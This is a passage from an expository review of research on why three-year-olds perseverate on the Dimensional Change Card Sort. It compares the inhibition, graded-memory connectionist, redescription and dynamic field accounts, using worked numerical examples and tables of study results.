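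Saying "a truck" could shift the child's attention, prompt reflection, or strengthen the child's memory of the shape rule just before it is needed, so the naming effect doesn't show which theory is right.

### Whether "inhibition" only renames the failure

*Developmental Science* published two commentaries with the 2003 article. Happaney and Zelazo defended CCC theory in one. In the other, Munakata, Morton and Yerys asked whether inhibiting, disengaging, refocusing and switching are separate processes or one, and how these terms do more than describe what the child fails to do. They also thought the reasoning was circular, because weak inhibition can't explain why children fail to switch if that failure is the only evidence for it.

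Kirkham and Diamond replied that inhibition is a separate process that makes the other three possible. They said their account was not circular because, before running the experiments, they had predicted which versions of the task would be easier or harder. They added that one could make the same complaint about a theory that infers weak memory from poor sorting.

The predictions about attention mostly came out right. But they follow from the idea that attention is stuck on the old feature, and don't depend on the further claim that children must suppress that feature to get unstuck. A child who says "a truck" might instead be boosting attention to the new feature.

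In their reply, Kirkham and Diamond do make a prediction specifically about inhibition. They assume, as in the revised CCC theory, that a child who sorts by color suppresses shape and must later undo this. If the cards in the first game match a target in color only, there is no competing shape to suppress, so three-year-olds should then pass the usual second game. This is a risky prediction because they normally fail that game.

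The prediction also complicates the theory, because the child is supposedly too weak at inhibition to ignore color in the second game, yet must have inhibited shape quite well in the first. Both claims can be true if ignoring a feature is easier before it has ever guided the child's sorting, but the theory would then need an account of when inhibition works and when it doesn't. Lasting suppression of shape would at least help explain why children failed to sort green rabbits and yellow boats by shape after sorting red and blue ones by color. Attention stuck on red and blue can't explain those failures, because the new cards had no red or blue on them.

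### Whether a stronger hold on the new rule would be enough

Munakata and her coauthors also doubted that children need a separate ability to suppress competing rules. In their view, keeping the new rule strongly in mind makes those rules less active as a side effect.

Kirkham and colleagues reply in two ways. First, they argue that a rule can only become so active. They cite a computer model of attention by Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) that caps activation, and work by Houghton and coworkers (1996) in which activating the right option did not separate it from a rival unless the rival was also inhibited. Second, they argue that suppression can happen without strengthening. Kirkham and Diamond cite research on sentence comprehension by Gernsbacher and Faust (1991), who found that the wrong meanings of words became less active without the right ones becoming more active. This is decent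 evidence that suppression is not always a by-product of strengthening, but it doesn't show that suppression is what three-year-olds lack.

Kirkham and Diamond also argue that a child is unlikely to remember the rule when answering a question, forget it a moment later while sorting, and remember it again for the next question. This argument would be strong if memory were all or nothing, but Munakata and her coauthors think of memory as a matter of degree. On their view, the child's memory could stay equally weak throughout while only the difficulty of the task changes.

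Other tasks for young children leave the same ambiguity. In the day-night task, a child says "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. Three-year-olds do very badly, even though there are only two rules. When the words are "dog" and "pig" instead, even the youngest children tested find it easy. They can clearly hold two arbitrary rules in mind, which Kirkham and colleagues count in favor of inhibition. The result also fits the graded memory account, because what children normally call the sun doesn't compete with "dog".

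Kirkham and Diamond "agree wholeheartedly" that children's memory for a new rule may be strong enough when there is no conflict but too weak when there is. They say this is because conflict adds a need for inhibition, while Munakata and her coauthors say it requires a stronger memory. More experiments with conflict cards are unlikely to decide between these explanations. Questions without conflict would be a better test, because a stronger memory could still help children answer them but there would be nothing to suppress.

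## The view that the new rule is held in mind too weakly

Yuko Munakata and her coauthors think that a three-year-old can know the shape rule well enough to answer a question about it, but not well enough to sort by it. On their view, a child can hold a rule in mind more or less strongly, and a weakly held rule is enough only when nothing competes with it. A knowledge question is therefore easier for the child than a conflict card.

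This graded account comes from connectionism, an approach that models thinking with networks of simple units loosely based on neurons. Each unit has a level of activity and affects other units through connections of varying strength. The network represents something, such as a rule, as a pattern of activity across its units. Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist models of development*, explain that such a pattern can be stronger or weaker, depending on how many units take part, how active they are and how much noise there is.

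They give a similar explanation of infants who search for a toy in its old hiding place. These infants sometimes look at the right place while reaching for the wrong one. In a network that Munakata built in 1998, a weak memory of the toy's new location was enough to direct the gaze but not the reach. She had made the gaze part update more often than the reaching part, because infants in these experiments can look freely but can reach only at certain moments.

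In the card-sorting task, a knowledge question is easy because it doesn't mention color. The number of responses doesn't make it easy, since the child answers the question once, just as the child sorts a card once. The account needs a specific reason like this in each case, because "weak knowledge passes easy tests" could explain almost any result if researchers decided afterward which tests were easy.

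### Active and latent memory

Munakata distinguishes two kinds of memory, which can conflict. Active memory is the ongoing activity of units that represent what matters now, such as the rule for the current game. Latent memory is a change in the connections between units, left by past use. A child who has put several red cards in the right-hand tray has a latent bias toward putting red things there, even if the child is no longer thinking about the color game.

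Munakata and her coauthors link active memory to the prefrontal cortex and latent memory to areas farther back in the brain. Munakata and McClelland suggest that one reason for having separate systems is that a single set of units can't be both richly connected and isolated. Units with many strong connections to one another are good at filling in related knowledge from a partial cue, but activity spreads easily among them, which makes it hard to keep one thing in mind through a delay or a distraction. More isolated units are better at that.

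At the start of the first game, children have little latent bias to overcome, so even a weak active memory of the rule is enough. By the second game, their memory of the new rule must be strong enough to overcome a bias toward the old one. This explains why a child who fails to switch to shape can sort well by shape if it comes first.

### The network model

In 2002, Morton and Munakata built a network that does the card-sorting task. Buss and Spencer (2014), in *The emergent executive*, describe its four parts:

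- **Input:** units for what the card shows, what the experimenter says and which rule applies.
- **Hidden layer:** units between the input and the output, which represent particular features, such as red or truck.
- **Prefrontal layer:** units that represent color or shape as the dimension that matters now. They boost the effect of the relevant features on the network's choice.
- **Output:** units for the choice between the two target cards.

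The network learns by a rule often summarized as "units that fire together wire together," which psychologists call Hebbian learning. The connection between two units grows in proportion to the product of their activities:

change in connection = learning rate × activity of one unit × activity of the other

In the color game, the unit for red and the unit for the right-hand target are active at the same time, so the connection between them grows stronger. According to Buss and Spencer, this happens only for the features that the network is using to sort, so the color game leaves a bias toward sorting by color.

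This kind of learning needs no feedback, so it suits a task in which the experimenter gives none. It strengthens whatever response the network makes, right or wrong. Each mistake in the second game should therefore make the next one more likely, which might partly explain why children tend to get either every card right or every card wrong.

The prefrontal units also excite themselves, so once a rule unit is active, some of its activity feeds back and helps keep it active. Morton and Munakata use the strength of these self-exciting connections to represent age, as does Munakata's earlier model of infant search. In that earlier model, according to LibreTexts' *Development of PFC Active Memory Strength and the A-not-B Task*, these connections are the only means of keeping information active, and "older" networks simply have stronger ones.

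A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the experimenter's instruction adds 0.2 to a rule unit's activity at each moment, and the unit keeps a fixed fraction of its activity from the moment before. If the fraction is 0.5, as in a "younger" network, the activity rises from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.35 and levels off at 0.4. If the fraction is 0.75, as in an "older" network, it levels off at 0.8, so the same instruction produces a memory twice as strong. The memory also lasts longer. Two moments after the instruction stops, activity has fallen to 0.1 in the younger network and 0.45 in the older one.

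### How a stronger rule leads to switching

Those strengths, 0.4 and 0.8, are enough to illustrate the whole account. Suppose the target cards are a blue rabbit on the left and a red boat on the right. A child has just finished the color game, which left a latent pull of 0.6 toward the right-hand tray for anything red. The child is now playing the shape game, in which rabbits go on the left, and chooses whichever tray has the stronger pull.

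| What the child has to answer | Pull to the left, from the shape rule | Pull to the right, from the color game | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where do the rabbits go in the shape game?" | 0.4 | 0 | Left, correct |
| The same question | 0.8 | 0 | Left, correct |
| A card with a red rabbit | 0.4 | 0.6 | Right, wrong |
| The same card | 0.8 | 0.6 | Left, correct |

Even the weaker rule gives the right answer to the question, because the question doesn't mention red and so doesn't trigger the old bias. The card triggers that bias, which only the stronger rule overcomes. Asking about *red* rabbits would also trigger it, which fits Munakata and Yerys's finding that many children get such questions wrong.

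The latent pull is 0.6 at both ages, so the older child hasn't erased the old bias and has no special process for suppressing it. In this kind of network, possible responses compete, so when one becomes more active, the others become less active. Munakata and her coauthors think this competition produces what looks like inhibition.

The example also shows how a gradual change can produce a sudden improvement. If the strength of the rule rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the child goes from getting every conflict card wrong to getting every one right. The child has the same rules as before and only holds one a little more strongly, whereas in Zelazo and Frye's theory the child would need a new level of rules to improve this way.

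Strengthening the new rule can't always overcome the old habit. If the rule's activity can't go above 1 and the habit has a pull of 1.2, the child will always follow the habit unless something weakens it. Kirkham and colleagues think inhibition is necessary in such cases. It is unclear whether sorting five or six cards could create so strong a habit in a child.

The opposite problem seems more serious, because children also perseverate after sorting just one card in the first game. Munakata and McClelland write that learning in connectionist models is typically gradual, so one card should leave only a small bias. If that bias were 0.2, a child with a rule strength of 0.4 would switch easily. Defenders of the account could reply that the child has also watched a demonstration, or that some three-year-olds hold the rule much more weakly than 0.4. Either could be true, but if both numbers are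 free to vary, the model can fit perseveration after almost any amount of practice.

### Predictions and gaps

The model led to new experiments. Morton and Munakata found that their network switched better if, before the second game, it practiced with inputs that had only the newly relevant feature. Brace, Morton and Munakata (2006) tested similar practice with three-year-olds. Between the two games, the children sorted cards that at first showed only the new feature. The old feature then gradually appeared from card to card, until the children were sorting ordinary conflict cards. Buss and Spencer report that these children did significantly better in the second game than children who had practiced with irrelevant features.

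The result fits the idea that practice builds a latent bias toward the new rule, which can offset the old one. It also fits the attention account, since practice gives children time to get used to attending to shape before color returns.

Other results are harder to explain with the model. For example, after a color game with red and blue cards, children also fail with green rabbits and yellow boats. The model's latent bias is toward particular trays for red and blue, so it should not affect the new colors. Buss and Spencer list this among the findings that the model has not been extended to explain. They attribute the problem to the model's lack of any real representation of dimensions, because its rule units connect only to particular features. They also point out that nobody has used the model to reproduce the actual proportions of children who pass and fail. Buss and Spencer were proposing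 a rival model, but these criticisms are fair. The general idea of weak and strong memories could still be right, but it would need a network in which the first game leaves a bias toward color in general.

### Children who switch answer faster

To measure how strongly a child holds a rule without relying on sorting, Munakata and her coauthors timed the child's answers to simple questions about the rule. In their models, a response occurs when activity reaches a threshold, and activity reaches it sooner when the rule is stronger. Children who switch should therefore answer faster than children who perseverate, even if both groups answer correctly. An inhibition account gives no reason to expect this difference.

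Cepeda and Munakata tested the prediction in 2007 with a harder, computerized version of the task. Children sorted by shape, then by color, then by size, touching one of three targets (a large blue cat, a small yellow fish and a medium red bird). The analysis included 26 children aged about 5 years 9 months to 6 years 10 months, of whom 13 switched and 13 perseverated. After the first game, each perseverator sorted at most 4 of 36 conflict cards correctly, while each switcher sorted at least 25 correctly.

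Before the conflict cards in each game, the children answered simple questions about the rule, such as which picture to press for a small one in the size game. Both groups were highly accurate, but the switchers were about 308 milliseconds faster. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age and general speed. It also appeared in the first game, when the children had no old rule to suppress, so it is hard to attribute to inhibition.

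General speed may still explain part of the difference. When the computer simply prompted children to press the cat, the switchers took 743 milliseconds on average and the perseverators 881. This gap was not statistically significant, but with 13 children in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers adjusted for this gap, but such adjustments are imprecise in a sample this small.

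The targets still had irrelevant features. A child asked about cats had to touch a cat that was large and blue, so children who were good at ignoring size and color might have answered faster. Blackwell, Cepeda and Munakata (2009), in *When simple things are meaningful*, removed this possibility. They tested 42 five- and six-year-olds, with an average age of six, on a similar three-game task. Twelve children switched and 30 perseverated. As before, the switchers answered the simple questions faster, taking 1,229 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,678 for the perseverators.

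The same children then played a "pattern game" with only two targets, one showing stripes and the other dots. The computer either named the stripes or showed a patch of them, and asked which target to tap. The targets had no other feature to ignore. The switchers again answered faster (p < .01), and the difference between the groups accounted for about 17% of the variation left after adjusting for age and general speed. Answering speed was also a better predictor of whether a child would switch than either age or general speed.

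Blackwell and colleagues checked several other explanations for the switchers' advantage. If switchers were just better at putting the previous task out of mind, their advantage should have been greatest on the first question. If they were better at moving from one target to the other, it should have appeared mainly when the answer changed from stripes to dots or back. Neither pattern appeared. The children also looked for animals behind two rocks, one of which was correct 90% of the time. Switchers needed 19.8 tries on average to learn which rock to choose, and perseverators needed 18.3, so the switchers were not simply more motivated or quicker to learn.

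These two experiments are the best evidence for the graded account, because they confirmed a prediction that did not obviously follow from rival accounts. Blackwell and colleagues argue that the results are also a problem for theories about higher-order rules or describing a card in a new way, since the pattern game has one set of rules and nothing to redescribe. But they suggest that a strong memory may be what allows children to use higher-order rules and redescribe cards, since a child who can keep both games in mind can compare them more easily. If so, Zelazo and Frye could be right about what older children do, and Munakata could be right that a strong memory makes it possible.

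It is less clear that answering speed measures the strength of a rule. A child hardly needs a rule to tap stripes when asked about stripes. Blackwell and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem surprising for children to keep a goal in mind for such easy questions, and suggest that telling them to answer "as fast as you can" encouraged it. The faster children may instead have been better at acting promptly on what an adult had just said, which would also help them switch. The studies also compared children who differed in many ways, so they can't show that a stronger memory caused the switching. And the children were about six, so the same difference may not separate three-year-olds who pass the standard task from those who fail it.

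### Children who hear the rule before every card

The most natural objection to this view is that the experimenter repeats the new rules before every card, as Zelazo and colleagues emphasize. If the problem were weak memory of the rules, these reminders should fix it.

Munakata answers that a child can be told a rule and still hold it only weakly. In the calculation above, the younger network received the instruction continuously, yet its activity leveled off at 0.4. A reminder supplies input, but the self-exciting connections determine how much that input raises the network's activity. A child might therefore hear, understand and correctly repeat the rule without holding it strongly enough to sort a conflict card by it.

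This view implies that enough extra support should help children follow the new rule. If the input in the example doubled to 0.4, the younger network would reach 0.8 and sort correctly. Some evidence for this comes from older children. Blackwell and colleagues cite a study in which six-year-olds had to switch to judging a speaker's emotion from tone of voice. The children stuck with the old rule more when the experimenter reminded them less often.

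Jordan and Morton (2008) gave children a different kind of support by putting extra pictures on either side of the card they had to sort, such as patches of the matching color in a color game. Buss and Spencer report that children switched better with the patches, and think the patches helped keep the new rule active. But the patches also make color more noticeable, so Kirkham and colleagues could equally argue that they shifted the children's attention.

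Infants can perseverate even when nothing has gone out of sight. In one task, an infant can pull either of two towels, one with a toy on it and one with a toy behind it. Infants pull the correct towel at first, but when the experimenter swaps the sides, they keep pulling on the old side, although the towel with the toy on it is in plain view. Stedron, Sahni and Munakata (2005), in *Common Mechanisms for Working Memory and Attention*, addressed this problem with a network model of working memory. Munakata and McClelland, describing earlier work on the same problem, explain that a network with weak active memory falls back on its latent bias even when its input contains all the information it needs.

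The explanation is consistent, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of memory. An infant looking at a toy doesn't need to remember where it is, and a child who has just heard the shape rule has had little time to forget it. On this account, they lack the ability to keep the relevant information active enough to guide what they do. That is close to what Kirkham and colleagues mean by directing attention, and the two views now differ mostly on whether children must also actively suppress the old response. *When in competition against engrained habits* concedes that computer models repeatedly do without separate inhibitory control, but holds that "real life seems to indicate otherwise." A working model shows that stronger memory could be enough to produce switching, but not whether children switch that way.

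Blackwell and colleagues suggest testing this view more directly by changing how strongly children hold a rule and seeing whether they switch. This is hard to do without changing anything else. For example, reminding children more often or surrounding a card with patches of the right color may strengthen the rule, but it also gives them another reason to look at the right feature.

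## The view that children must learn to describe one object in two ways

Josef Perner and his coworkers think that three-year-olds keep sorting by color because they don't understand that one thing can count as two kinds of thing. The same card is "a red one" in the color game and "a rabbit" in the shape game. On this view, which psychologists call the redescription account, a child who has settled on "a red one" still sees the card that way after hearing the shape rules, and so puts it with the other red things.

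Zelazo and colleagues describe a strong and a weak version of this view. In the strong version, three-year-olds lack the concept of a perspective, so they can't understand that two descriptions of a card could both be right. In the weak version, they can understand this in principle, but they become much more likely to do so at about four, when they acquire the concept.

Kirkham and her coauthors would agree with much of this, but they think the child cannot suppress the old way of seeing the card, while Perner's group thinks the child lacks an insight. *Preschool Children's Performance in Task Switching on the Dimensional Change Card Sort* (Diamond, Carlson and Beck, 2005) quotes a passage in which Kloo and Perner attribute the improvement to "a conceptual change," without assuming that children's self-control improves.

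Three-year-olds can easily name both the color and the shape of a card, which is a problem for this view. A defender could answer that calling a rabbit red only adds a detail about the rabbit, whereas the color game requires a child to treat it as a different kind of thing. But Deák and Maratsos (1998), whom Zelazo and colleagues cite as an exception to the usual findings, reported that preschoolers use several words for the same object.

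Children may have trouble only when they must compare two views of the same thing. Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues (2012) used color filters so that a child and an adult saw the same picture in different colors. Three-year-olds could not judge which color each person saw, even when they could answer by pointing to color samples. Yet they could take an adult's view well enough to work out which of two objects the adult was calling by a certain color, regardless of how the objects looked to the children.

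This supports Perner's general idea, but the idea fits the card-sorting task imperfectly. The experimenter never asks the child to compare two descriptions, only to use one and then the other. If a child can set aside their own view of an object to follow an adult's, it seems they should be able to set aside "a red one" when an adult says "rabbit."

### Games in which a rabbit stays a rabbit

If children struggle because they must redescribe the card, they should find it easy to follow new rules that don't require a new description. Perner and Lang (2002), in *What causes 3‐year‐olds' difficulty on the dimensional change card sorting task?*, tested this with 56 three- and four-year-olds, who played the standard task and three variations. The four versions differed in whether the second game used a new dimension or reversed the old rules, and in whether the cards clashed visually with the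 target cards.

Only the standard task, which has both a new dimension and a clash, was difficult. On average, children sorted 3.55 of five cards correctly in that task, and at least 4.6 in each of the others. Brooks and colleagues (2003) also found that three-year-olds can switch in a reversal game. The redescription account predicts this, because a truck that goes with trucks in the first game and with stars in the second can be described as a truck in both.

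Children's success without target cards is harder to explain on this account. They still have to redescribe a red rabbit, treating it as a red thing in the first game and as a rabbit in the second. A possible reply is that target cards need redescribing too, since the blue rabbit above a tray first marks the place for blue things and then the place for rabbits. Without target cards, the child would have less to redescribe.

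The order of the games also made a large difference in Perner and Lang's experiment. Three-year-olds who started with the standard task sorted an average of 0.50 out of five cards correctly. When the standard task came after one or more of the easier games, the average was at least 4.0. A child is unlikely to acquire the concept of a perspective in a few minutes, so this result counts against the strong version of the account. The weaker version fits the result better, because children who can already redescribe a card in principle might need only a little practice. But the easier games could have helped in other ways, for example by getting children used to rule changes.

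A reversal game can also be hard when it requires no redescription. Diamond and colleagues cite work by Brooks, Hanauer and Rosman (2001) in which the trucks and stars came in both yellow and blue. Color was irrelevant in both games, and children never had to describe a truck as anything else, but three-year-olds failed. Variation in a second feature seems to be enough to cause trouble, which the redescription account does not predict.

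Reversal games may usually be easy simply because placing a card takes time. Simpson, Lipscombe and Carroll (2022), in *Why are some inhibitory tasks easy for preschool children when most are*, compared two games with the same rules. In one, children put a sun card in the moon's tray and a moon card in the sun's tray. In the other, they heard "sun" or "moon" and touched the opposite picture. The 24 children were right 89% of the time when placing cards and 61% when touching pictures. They took about 3.0 seconds to place a card and 1.2 seconds to touch a picture.

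Another experiment, with 32 children, varied the pace of the task. When children could take the cards from a pile instead of waiting for the experimenter to hand them over, their accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points. When the experimenter made them wait two seconds before pointing, it rose by about 8 points.

Responding slowly helps children reverse a rule. But children also place cards in the standard task, presumably at a similar pace, and most three-year-olds still fail it. Slowness therefore can't explain why reversing a rule is easier than changing to a new dimension, so Perner and Lang's comparison still holds.

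### Putting color and shape on different things

In *Disentangling dimensions in the dimensional change card-sorting task*, Kloo and Perner (2005) still had children switch between sorting by color and sorting by shape, but put the color and the shape on separate objects. Instead of a red cherry, a card showed the outline of a cherry next to a filled red circle. Children could think of the outline as a cherry and the circle as a red thing in both games, so neither object needed a second description. In three experiments, three- and four-year-olds switched considerably better with these cards.

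Diamond and colleagues point out that a child could have passed by looking at one side of the card for color and the other side for shape. To prevent this, they put a black shape on a colored background, so the color surrounded the shape. They tested 57 children aged about two and a half to three and a half. Roughly twice as many switched with these cards as with ordinary ones, and children could switch about six months earlier.

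Both groups had reason to expect these results. Perner's group would say the child has nothing to redescribe, and Diamond's would say the child has no old way of thinking about the shape to suppress. The results are harder to explain with Zelazo and Frye's original theory, because separating the features leaves the tree of rules unchanged. Zelazo and colleagues had predicted that separation would not help, and it didn't when they separated the features on the cards to be sorted but not on the target cards. Kloo and Perner made the same change and found a large improvement. The difference may come from how the cards were drawn, since Diamond and colleagues describe the separation in the earlier experiments as "rather unusual."

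Separating the features only on the target cards did not help children in either group's experiments. This suggests that redescribing the target cards is not a large part of children's difficulty, which weakens the redescription account's best explanation of why they succeed when there are no target cards.

Diamond and colleagues argue that their account explains more of the evidence. They again cite adults' slower switching, which is no more decisive here than it was against Zelazo and Frye. They also point out that three-year-olds fail the day-night task, which doesn't require them to redescribe anything, and that children master it at about the same age as card sorting. But children might master two tasks at the same age for different reasons.

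### The link with understanding false beliefs

The redescription account is attractive mainly because it connects card sorting with a skill that seems unrelated, understanding false beliefs. In one test of this skill, a dog leaves his bone in one kennel, and while he is away his master moves it to another. The child has to say where the dog will look. Three-year-olds tend to choose the kennel where the bone really is. Children usually begin to answer correctly at around four, when they also begin to pass the card-sorting task.

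Perner proposes that both tasks require the concept of a perspective. To predict what the dog will do, a child has to understand that the bone is in one place from the child's perspective and in another from the dog's. To switch games, the child has to understand that the same card counts as a red one in one game and as a rabbit in the other.

The false-belief test may simply be another test of inhibition, because the child must resist pointing to the bone. Perner, Lang and Kloo (2002), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, checked this by also asking children to explain a mistake that had already happened. In one story, twins put a ball in a box. One twin leaves, and the other moves the ball to a different box. The first twin returns and looks in the empty box, and the experimenter asks why. Pointing to the ball would not answer that question, so the child should have less to resist.

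In the first experiment, with 56 children aged three to six, card sorting correlated equally strongly with predicting a mistake and explaining one (r = .65 for both). The second experiment, with 73 children, gave a less tidy result:

| Correlation with card sorting | Before adjustment | After adjusting for age, vocabulary and understanding of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a mistake | .60 | .42 |
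| Predicting a mistake | .39 | .14 (not significant) |

Children in the second experiment also did a task in which they pressed a button for one signal and held back for another. How well they held back did not correlate significantly with card sorting (r = .20). Together, these results are good evidence that the link doesn't come simply from stopping a response. Diamond and colleagues also cite Stummer (2001), in which children who accepted two names for the same thing tended to be better at switching, as the redescription account predicts.

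None of this shows that a concept of perspectives produces the improvement in sorting. Perner and colleagues list several other possible reasons for the link, including Zelazo and Frye's theory and the growth of a brain region that both skills depend on. They accept that their data don't rule these out. Diamond and colleagues cite three studies that followed children over time and found that inhibition, together with holding information in mind, predicted later understanding of other minds, but not the reverse. This is some evidence against the view that a new understanding of perspectives lets children control what they do.

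### A model of objects and words

Aaron Buss and John Spencer also think the difficulty is in how the child represents the card, but their explanation doesn't require the child to learn a new concept. In their dynamic field model, children gradually form stronger connections between words such as "shape" and the features they refer to. Eventually, hearing "shape" is enough for an object's shape to guide what children do.

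*Dynamic Field Theory of Executive Function* (McCraw, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's two connected parts in detail. The part for objects has three fields. A field is a population of simulated neurons, each of which responds most to a particular value, such as a hue or a position. One field represents positions from left to right, and its activity determines which tray the model chooses. Another represents colors at particular positions, such as red on the right, and the third does the same for shapes. The model represents a red rabbit in the right-hand tray through activity for "red" and "rabbit" at that position.

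In the general theory, the part for words links a word such as "red" to a particular hue and "color" to the whole dimension. The card-sorting model simplifies this to two units, one for "color" and one for "shape." Each unit excites every neuron in its own field, and the field excites it in return. When one unit becomes active, it suppresses the other.

The standard equation for a field, leaving out random noise, is:

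τ · du(x, t)/dt = −u(x, t) + h + S(x, t) + ∫ w(x − x′) · g(u(x′, t)) dx′

- u(x, t) is the activity at point x in the field at time t. In the color field, x stands for both a hue and a position.
- τ sets how slowly activity changes.
- −u(x, t) makes activity fade unless something keeps it up.
- h is the resting level, which is negative. The threshold is usually zero, so a neuron at rest is below it.
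- S(x, t) is the total input from the cards, the other fields, the word units and traces of earlier sorting. Some descriptions treat a trace as a rise in the resting level, which has the same effect.
- The last term adds up the influence of all the other points, x′. The function g is near 0 for points well below the threshold and near 1 for points well above it. The weight w is positive for points close together and negative for points farther apart, so active neurons excite their neighbors and inhibit the rest.

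While every point is well below the threshold, the last term is close to zero and activity settles at h + S. Once a point passes the threshold, the last term begins to affect activity. The active neurons excite one another and inhibit competing neurons, which leaves a single stable peak. A peak in the position field is the model's choice of tray.

### One card in the second game

Suppose the target cards are a blue rabbit on the left and a red boat on the right, and the model has just finished the color game, in which it put every red rabbit on the right. This left a trace for red on the right, which agrees with the target cards. Because the red cards were also rabbits, the game left a trace for rabbits on the right too, which conflicts with the target rabbit on the left.

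The experimenter now announces the shape game, which raises the resting level of the "shape" unit. When a red rabbit appears, this unit becomes active before the "color" unit and boosts the whole shape field. The size of the boost depends on how strongly the word and the field have become connected.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this decides the choice. A target card contributes 1.0 to the input for its features at its position, and a trace contributes 0.4. The word "shape" adds 0.2 throughout the shape field in a younger model and 0.6 in an older one. With h at −1.1, a point passes the threshold only if its input exceeds 1.1, and it sends the excess to the position field.

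| Red rabbit in the shape game | Input for red on the right | Input for rabbit on the left | Input for rabbit on the right | Sent to left / right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger model, shape game first | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 / 0 | Left, correct |
| Younger model, after the color game | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.3 | Right, wrong |
| Older model, after the color game | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.3 | Left, correct |

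The younger model can sort by shape, but its boost is too weak to overcome the lingering effect of the color game. It makes the mistake even though the "shape" unit is active, as the instruction requires. With the same numbers, a question about rabbits that didn't mention color would provide no input for red, so the model would choose the left-hand tray. This may also explain how a child can answer the question correctly and then sort the card incorrectly.

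The full model also includes noise and competition within each field. Buss and his coworkers ran it many times, with a different connection strength for each simulated child. The simulations reproduced how three- and four-year-olds perform on many versions of the task, including some in which children still fail after the features on the cards change. That is a more demanding test than Morton and Munakata's network has passed, although a model with many adjustable quantities has more ways to fit the results.

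### What each account explains

The dynamic field model better explains why the details of the first game matter. McCraw and colleagues report that most three-year-olds switch to sorting by shape when the cards in the color game are exactly like the target cards and conflict cards appear only in the shape game. In the model, the color game then leaves a trace for rabbits on the left, where they belong in the shape game. In the example above, this would raise the younger model's input for rabbits on the left from 1.2 to 1.6, enough for it to choose correctly. The redescription account has more difficulty explaining this result, because the child has still spent the first game treating things as red or blue and must now treat them as rabbits or boats.

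The model also explains gradual improvement more easily, since the connection between a word and a field can grow slightly stronger without the child acquiring a new concept. If the model is right, naming the relevant feature helps because it brings the word into use just before the child sorts the card.

The redescription account, however, offers a reason for the link with false beliefs, which the model was not built to explain. It also gives a simple explanation of reversal games, which look difficult for the model, at least as McCraw and colleagues describe it. Boosting the shape field strengthens the match between a truck and the target truck, but in a reversal game the truck has to go with the star. The model would need another way to represent that rule.

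Evidence that word learning matters is mixed. Lowery, Nikam and Buss (2022), in *Dimensional label learning contributes to the development of executive functions*, tested 25 children at 33 months and at 45 months. Children who were better at naming colors and shapes, or at finding them when asked, were no better at card sorting a year later. However, their brain activity while naming predicted their sorting, as it did in McCraw and colleagues' study. So if word learning matters, it must involve more than giving the right word. This is plausible, since children generally know these words by about two and a half, long before most can switch sorting rules.

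Both accounts could be partly right. Children may discover that one card can have two descriptions by learning that "color" and "shape" refer to different aspects of the same thing. Bardikoff and Sabbagh found that preschoolers switch better after practice in combining shapes with colors, which fits either account.

### Whether control depends on the situation

Sabine Doebel (2020) argues that psychologists should stop looking for separate components of executive function, such as inhibition and switching. As McCraw and colleagues describe her argument, children learn to use control for particular purposes, and how well they do so depends on the knowledge, beliefs, values and preferences that a situation activates. In card sorting, these could include what a child knows about shapes and colors and whether the child cares about following the rules of an adult's game. Doebel's argument also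 implies that performance on one task predicts performance on another only to the extent that both draw on the same knowledge and values.

McCraw and colleagues agree that the situation matters, and they see children's understanding of words such as "shape" as one example of the knowledge Doebel has in mind. But they object that she doesn't specify how this knowledge changes what a child does. Saying that a child needs to understand shape doesn't explain how that understanding leads the child to put a red rabbit in the correct tray. The dynamic field model, by contrast, provides a sequence of steps that researchers can simulate and test.

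The objection is fair, but the model achieves this precision by covering much less. It represents colors, shapes, positions and two words, but not a child's reasons for wanting to play the new game correctly. If those reasons affect whether children switch, the model will need to represent them, and Doebel's account will need to explain how they influence the child's choice of tray.

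## Do the children really know the new rule?

Most of the debate about card sorting starts from the idea that a three-year-old who points to the correct tray for trucks knows the rule of the shape game. Zelazo and Frye accept this, as do defenders of the attention account. Munakata and her coauthors credit the child with less knowledge, since they think even a weakly held rule is enough for pointing.

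There are three ways to interpret the pointing. The child may know the new rule fully, but something keeps the child from using it to sort. The child may know it partially, well enough to pass an easy test but not a hard one. Or the child may know nothing about the rule except what the target cards show.

### What it takes to answer the usual question

Suppose the target cards are a blue rabbit on the left and a red boat on the right, and the experimenter asks, "Where do the rabbits go in the shape game?" The child can answer by pointing to the rabbit. A child who had heard no rules could probably do the same.

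A child can answer this question correctly while ignoring the words "in the shape game," because only one tray has a rabbit on it. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the child understands what the shape game is or knows that they are now playing it.

Sorting a red rabbit requires the child to resolve more conflict than answering a knowledge question does, because the card matches both targets and only the name of the game determines which match counts. This difference in conflict, rather than the difference between answering and acting, could account for the whole gap between what children say and how they sort. Researchers therefore need to test knowledge and sorting under equal conflict before they can conclude that children know a rule they fail to follow.

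The 1996 experiments only partly matched the question about the rule to the sorting task. When children answered both aloud, the type of response was the same, but the question still mentioned one feature and the card still had two.

The same doubt applies to a famous observation about adults. Luria and Homskaya reported in 1964 that some patients with frontal lobe damage consistently stated the correct sorting rules while sorting cards in ways that broke them. Rennie and colleagues compare three-year-olds to these patients. A patient who recites a rule does more than a child who points to a rabbit, because the patient has to produce the words without help from anything on the table. But reciting a rule, like pointing, involves no conflict. Some researchers have also asked children to restate the new rules during the task, though a child who heard the rules a few seconds ago may only be repeating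 them.

### Questions about red trucks

Munakata and Yerys (2001) made the question about the rule as difficult as sorting the card. After children had switched from the shape game to the color game, a standard knowledge question would be "Where do red things go in the color game?" The conflict question took the form "Where does the red truck go in the color game?" One target card was red and the other showed a truck, so the child had to use the name of the game to choose between them.

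Children who could answer the standard questions tended to get the conflict questions wrong. They tended to answer by the old rule, as they did when sorting, so they weren't just guessing because the longer question had confused them. When the questions involved the same conflict as the sorting task, the children's answers matched how they sorted.

Researchers can also match the tests the other way round, by making the cards as easy as the usual question. Rennie and his coauthors did this, in effect, when they gave children cards that each matched only one target. Putting the results together gives four combinations:

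| | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Nearly always correct | Many children wrong (Munakata and Yerys) |
| Sorting a card after the switch | 20 of 21 children switched (Rennie and colleagues) | 2 of 21 children switched (Rennie and colleagues) |

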